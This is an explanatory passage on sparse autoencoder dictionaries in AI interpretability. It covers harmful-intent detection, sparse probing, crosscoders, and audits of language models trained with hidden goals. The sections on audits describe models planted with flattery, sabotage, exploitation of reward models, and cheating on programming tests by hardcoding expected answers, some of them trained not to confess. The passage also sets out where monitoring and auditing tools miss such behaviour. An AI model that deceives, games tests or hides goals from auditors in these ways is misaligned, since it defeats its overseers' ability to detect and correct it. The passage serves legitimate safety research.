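A gap in a dictionary matters in practice only when somebody needs the missing concept. Researchers can test for this by using the dictionary for a task that simpler methods can also do, such as recognizing a harmful request, and comparing the results. Audits are a harder test because the auditor doesn't know beforehand which concept to look for.

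### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The task was to detect harmful user requests from the layer 20 activations. A harmful prompt kept its label even if the model complied, so the target was the user's intent, not the refusal direction from the earlier study.

The training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers altered some of them so that the wording was a poor indicator of intent. They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for a final test. The final test used other collections and kinds of alteration that were not in the training data.

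They expected the SAE to do best on this final test. A linear probe can use any direction in the activation, including one that separates the training prompts only by accident. A detector built from a few latents should be less prone to such accidents, provided that each latent stands for a real concept.

Instead, a linear probe on the original activations generalized better than the latents. Its area under the ROC curve was 1.0 in training and validation and above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. No single latent could fit even the training set. About 20 latents together fit it and did almost perfectly on the validation set, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts.

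The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope. Google had trained them on the chat model's activations over web text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues closed about half of the gap to the linear probe by fine-tuning the dictionaries on real chat data. Training new dictionaries on chat data alone worked about as well.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which removes the limit on the number of latents. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes on the original activations.

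| Dictionary | Training | Validation | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On new prompts, a probe on the original activations ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs, while a probe on the Gemma Scope reconstructions did so in about 1 in 20. The validation set hardly showed this loss, so someone who tested the dictionary only on familiar prompts would have concluded that it kept everything relevant.

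The reconstruction had evidently lost something useful for the task. It is less clear how much it lost, because the training prompts may not have been enough to identify the best direction in the reconstructions. A probe trained on reconstructions of the new prompts would show whether they still contained a better direction.

### A missing concept or no single concept

Smith and colleagues offer two main explanations. The model may represent harmful intent, or a few simple concepts that make it up, but the dictionary may lack them or represent them poorly. Alternatively, the model may have no such concept, in which case the linear probe combines many weak cues and even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for harmful intent.

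A small calculation shows how, under the second reading, a probe could be strong while individual latents are weak. Suppose that 100 independent cues are each half a standard deviation stronger in harmful prompts. One cue gives an area under the curve of 0.64, 20 together give 0.94, and all 100 give 0.9998. A dictionary with one latent for each cue would be complete, but no single latent would detect harm well.

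In that case, though, a probe on the full reconstruction would have all 100 cues and match the original. The measured loss on new prompts suggests that the dictionary lacked part of the signal, whether or not the model has a single concept of harm. The researchers guess that there were several causes. One is that accidental differences between the collections may have latents just as good as those for the real signal, so choosing a few latents would not protect against them.

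One result counts against the simplest version of the missing-concept reading, that the only problem was too few harmful requests in the SAE's training data. The researchers added the prompts used for the probes to that data, and in some runs they reset a share of the latents to make room for new concepts. Neither change made a significant difference, although the differences between training runs were large enough to hide a modest improvement.

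Even if the second reading is right, it doesn't help someone who wanted to use the dictionary much. People care about harmful intent whether or not the model has a unit for it, and an explanation in terms of 100 weak cues would be hard to use.

### Sparse probing on 113 tasks

Harmful intent could have been an unrepresentative test case. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

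For each task, they ranked latents by the difference in average activation between positive and negative examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a classifier on those. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained on the original activations. To avoid choosing the best method in hindsight, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and then uses it on the test data. The SAE counts as useful if adding it to the practitioner's options raises the final score.

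With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen the SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would have fallen slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which readable latents might help more: as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, and up to half of the labels flipped at random. The SAE gave no meaningful advantage in any of them.

Detection also depended little on dictionary width between 16,000 and a million latents, but it improved when more latents could be active at once. The small effect of width is weak evidence that a lack of latents for rare concepts was not the main problem in these tasks. But a wider dictionary also splits and absorbs more concepts, which could cancel the benefit of the ones it adds. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, later designs did slightly better, but the trend was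 not statistically significant.

In some of the failures, a concept only seemed to be present in the dictionary. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected that phrase in English sentences with an area under the curve of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. The latent did not fire on the French phrase, and it fired less in every other language they tried than it did in English. "Living room, in English" would be a more accurate description. Someone who relied on the published description would wrongly conclude that a French text about living rooms did not mention them.

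Another latent detected places in Italy with a score of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The dictionary had a latent for the concept, but a search of the English descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

The dictionary did have one advantage over a probe trained on labels from CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text disagreed with many of the labels, and three language models voting together also disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample. The latent was more accurate than the probe on the sentences with wrong labels. A probe learns the mistakes in its labels, but the latent was trained without these labels.

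An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. The study used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 of their tasks, the SAE's share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% after they gave the ordinary probes a comparable way to combine information from the whole prompt.

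### Finding concepts nobody asked for

Dictionaries may be poorly suited to detection. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results all come from tasks in which someone names the concept first, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, and the positive ones from tasks in which the concept is the answer, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. Even a familiar concept such as surprise counts as unknown here if the researcher could not have named it as the answer.

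The argument explains the detection results well. A reconstruction is computed from the activation, so it can't contain more information than the activation, and a probe trained on it should have no advantage when there are enough labels. Without labels, a probe can't be trained, but a dictionary still supplies a list of candidates that is short enough to search and more precise than a list of keywords.

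In a study of headlines, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted how many people clicked, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model directly or using topic models, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. Another study used the same approach to find which properties of a chatbot's answers predicted people's preferences. Raters in that data often preferred toxic answers, a pattern few researchers would have thought to test for.

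The two detection studies support part of this. Smith and colleagues looked through the latents that separated their training collections and noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have learned to treat a question as a sign that a text was harmless. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, and the removal also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues also inspected latents and found that the machine-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space.

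But a dictionary may not be necessary even here. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same fault. This method needs labels for some task, though not for the fault itself, so it can find only some of what a dictionary could.

Peng, Movva and colleagues add that discovery can work even with unreliable latents. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label new examples by hand and test the concept without using the latent again. This test would still give the right answer even if the latent had missed half of the relevant headlines.

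Testing discovered concepts on new data protects against false discoveries but doesn't reveal missing ones. Suppose five concepts affect how many people click on a headline, and the dictionary has latents for three. The researcher finds the three, tests each on new headlines, and confirms them all, but can't tell from the results that two more exist. In a detection task, by contrast, the researcher has labels for the missing concept, so the omission shows up as a poor score. Missing concepts therefore do the most harm in discovery, the use for which dictionaries are best suited.

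When there is an outcome to predict, comparing prediction scores provides a partial check. If the original embeddings predict clicks with an area under the curve of 0.80, and all the latents together reach only 0.72, the dictionary has probably lost relevant information. If the latents also reach 0.80 but the three named concepts reach only 0.72, the loss occurred when the researcher chose and named the concepts. The check can show that something is missing, but not what it is. An auditor looking for an unknown fault in a model usually has no such score to compare.

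### Models with something to hide

Researchers test whether auditors would notice an unknown fault by training a model to have a secret or a bad habit, then asking people who haven't been told what it is to find it.

The simplest secrets are single words. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. When the word was "smile", one latent in an existing dictionary fired strongly at many points in the hints. It is not surprising that the dictionary had a latent for such a common word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that knows the user's gender but refuses to say it, while its activations show a strong signal for "female". Such methods can work because a model has to represent a secret to act on it, but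 they still depend on a vocabulary that includes the secret.

A hidden goal is harder to express in a single word. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in the way it was scored, and three of them found the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result and takes two of its prompting techniques from that audit. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue plain text outside the chat format. Both can reveal what a model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. The audit shows that people can uncover a hidden goal, but not how much any one tool contributed.

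Human audits are also hard to repeat, because people who have learned a model's secret can't search for it again. AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of people, and 56 models instead of one. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests and made-up citations. To plant each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that showed it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

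The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in each setting it received one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many plain-text continuations | 58.0% |
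| Many invented user messages | 53.2% |
| Many answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. For each, a second language model, rather than the agent, wrote a varied set of prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that use activations helped on average only with models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

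### Whether missing latents caused the failures

The SAEs in AuditBench came from Goodfire, an interpretability company, which had trained them on LmSys-Chat-1M, the collection of chatbot conversations that gave better results in the refusal study. The dictionary was therefore not limited to web text, but it was trained on the ordinary Llama model, before any behaviour was planted. A concept that first arose with the planted behaviour could not have a latent of its own and would appear, if at all, as a combination of existing latents.

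Goodfire also removes latents on purpose. It removed about 3.5% of the latents in its dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B and about 30% of those in its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, counting both harmful and dead latents. Many of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. Removing them is a sensible precaution when customers can use latents to steer a model, but an auditor using the reduced dictionary would lack entries for some of the behaviour that audits are meant to find.

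A latent in the dictionary could still fail to reach the agent. The tool ran the model on 50 general questions about itself and kept the 50 strongest latents at each token. The dictionary's model card gives an average of 121 active latents, so this cut removed more than half of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discarded latents that seemed to concern only syntax, along with every token whose latents had no common theme. Latents for a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances might never have been active on the general questions.

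The results differed widely across three of the behaviours. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. On one version of this model, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The SAE helped because its dictionary had latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. With a tool that describes activations in sentences, the agent succeeded in 14 runs.

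In another case, the audit failed even though the dictionary had a relevant latent. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was related to the cheating but did not describe the cheating itself, and the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. A latent for "writes in the expected answers" might have been enough, but nobody tested whether the model represents that concept.

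The third model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that use activations helped, while invented user messages revealed the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. All three activation tools were applied to the same general questions, in which no user claims to work anywhere. That choice of questions is a more likely cause of the failure than a missing dictionary latent for "this user works at Anthropic", because the logit lens and the tool that writes sentences also failed, and neither uses the dictionary.

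Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model that was told what the planted behaviour was to judge whether each tool's output contained a strong clue to it. This separates cases where the agent overlooked a clue from cases where it never received one. They did not trace any failure to a missing latent, which would also require checking whether the behaviour's direction is in the activation but not in the reconstruction, as in the audit procedure for refusal. The closest example of a traced gap is still the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 from the previous section, whose SAE had no latent for exploiting reward models.

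Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training could be more diffuse. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoided this problem by studying unexpected, unplanted behaviour. They edited the prompts to find its cause and asked AI agents to predict the results of the edits. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

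### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor often also has the model from before fine-tuning. A dictionary trained on both versions could in principle list what the fine-tuning added, including concepts that a dictionary for the original model lacks. This is the purpose of a crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024.

Like the shared dictionary for four models, a crosscoder has one list of latents and a separate set of directions for each model. Let x₁ be the original model's activation for a token and x₂ the fine-tuned model's. Leaving out constants, the crosscoder computes

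z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

and training lowers the average of

loss = ‖x₁ − D₁z‖² + ‖x₂ − D₂z‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

where d₁ᵢ and d₂ᵢ are latent i's directions in the two models. If d₁ᵢ has a length near zero, the latent contributes only to the fine-tuned model, and researchers read it as a concept that fine-tuning introduced.

The sparsity penalty can produce such latents by mistake. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the original, and the penalty weight λ is 0.4. If the true strength is a and the crosscoder reconstructs it as r, the loss is (a − r)² + λr, which is lowest at r = a − 0.2, or at zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 0.8 in the fine-tuned model and nothing in the original, so the concept looks new even though fine-tuning only strengthened it. Researchers call this complete shrinkage. The missing 0.15 remains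 in the original model's reconstruction error, so estimating the strength again without the penalty would reveal the mistake.

The second artefact, latent decoupling, makes an unchanged concept look as if it had been replaced. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. Two separate latents, one for each model, have a penalty of λ each. The totals are equal, so the loss does not favour the shared latent, and an auditor may find that one concept seems to have vanished and another to have appeared. A crosscoder that limits the number of active latents avoids much of this, because the shared latent counts as one towards the limit and the separate latents count as two. It also lacks the penalty on strength that causes shrinkage.

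Even a perfect crosscoder would not show every change as a new latent. For example, a model trained to favour Russia's interests might use its existing concept of Russia in more situations without learning a new concept, and the existing concept would remain a shared latent. Someone who read only the list of new latents would miss this change, so comparing how often and how strongly the shared latents fire is also useful. As with any other dictionary, a crosscoder may also miss a behaviour that hardly ever occurs in the crosscoder's training text.

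Auditors can also compare the two models without a dictionary. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent examined the differences between activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

### What the laboratories do

Because of the harmful-intent study and similar results elsewhere, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They doubted that crosscoders and other related methods would transform the field soon. They kept SAEs as one tool among several and listed auditing among the uses that still looked promising. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that by December 2025 the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer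 whole networks to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Anthropic has used dictionary latents in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers used them to study whether the model recognized that it was being tested, and suppressed some of the representations involved to see whether it then behaved worse. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named this work as an influence on his team's change of direction.

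Such a test is hard to interpret if the model's behaviour stays the same. That behaviour may not depend on whether the model is being tested, or the model may detect tests using a representation that no latent in the dictionary captures. In the second case, suppressing the known latents leaves the detection intact.

Much of the auditing before a release relies on conversation instead. One of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, and Anthropic used it in assessing Claude 4. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent examine five models together. The pair identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. The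 saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so this is an easier test than AuditBench.

Auditors may learn less from conversations with models as the models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model doesn't write its reasoning down, an auditor has to read it from the model's activations.

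For years, the Anthropic team's main aim was to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how the parts work together. Lindsey says the team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour as it happens and tracing its causes. The team still works on dictionaries, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new kind of SAE. But a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such translation tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
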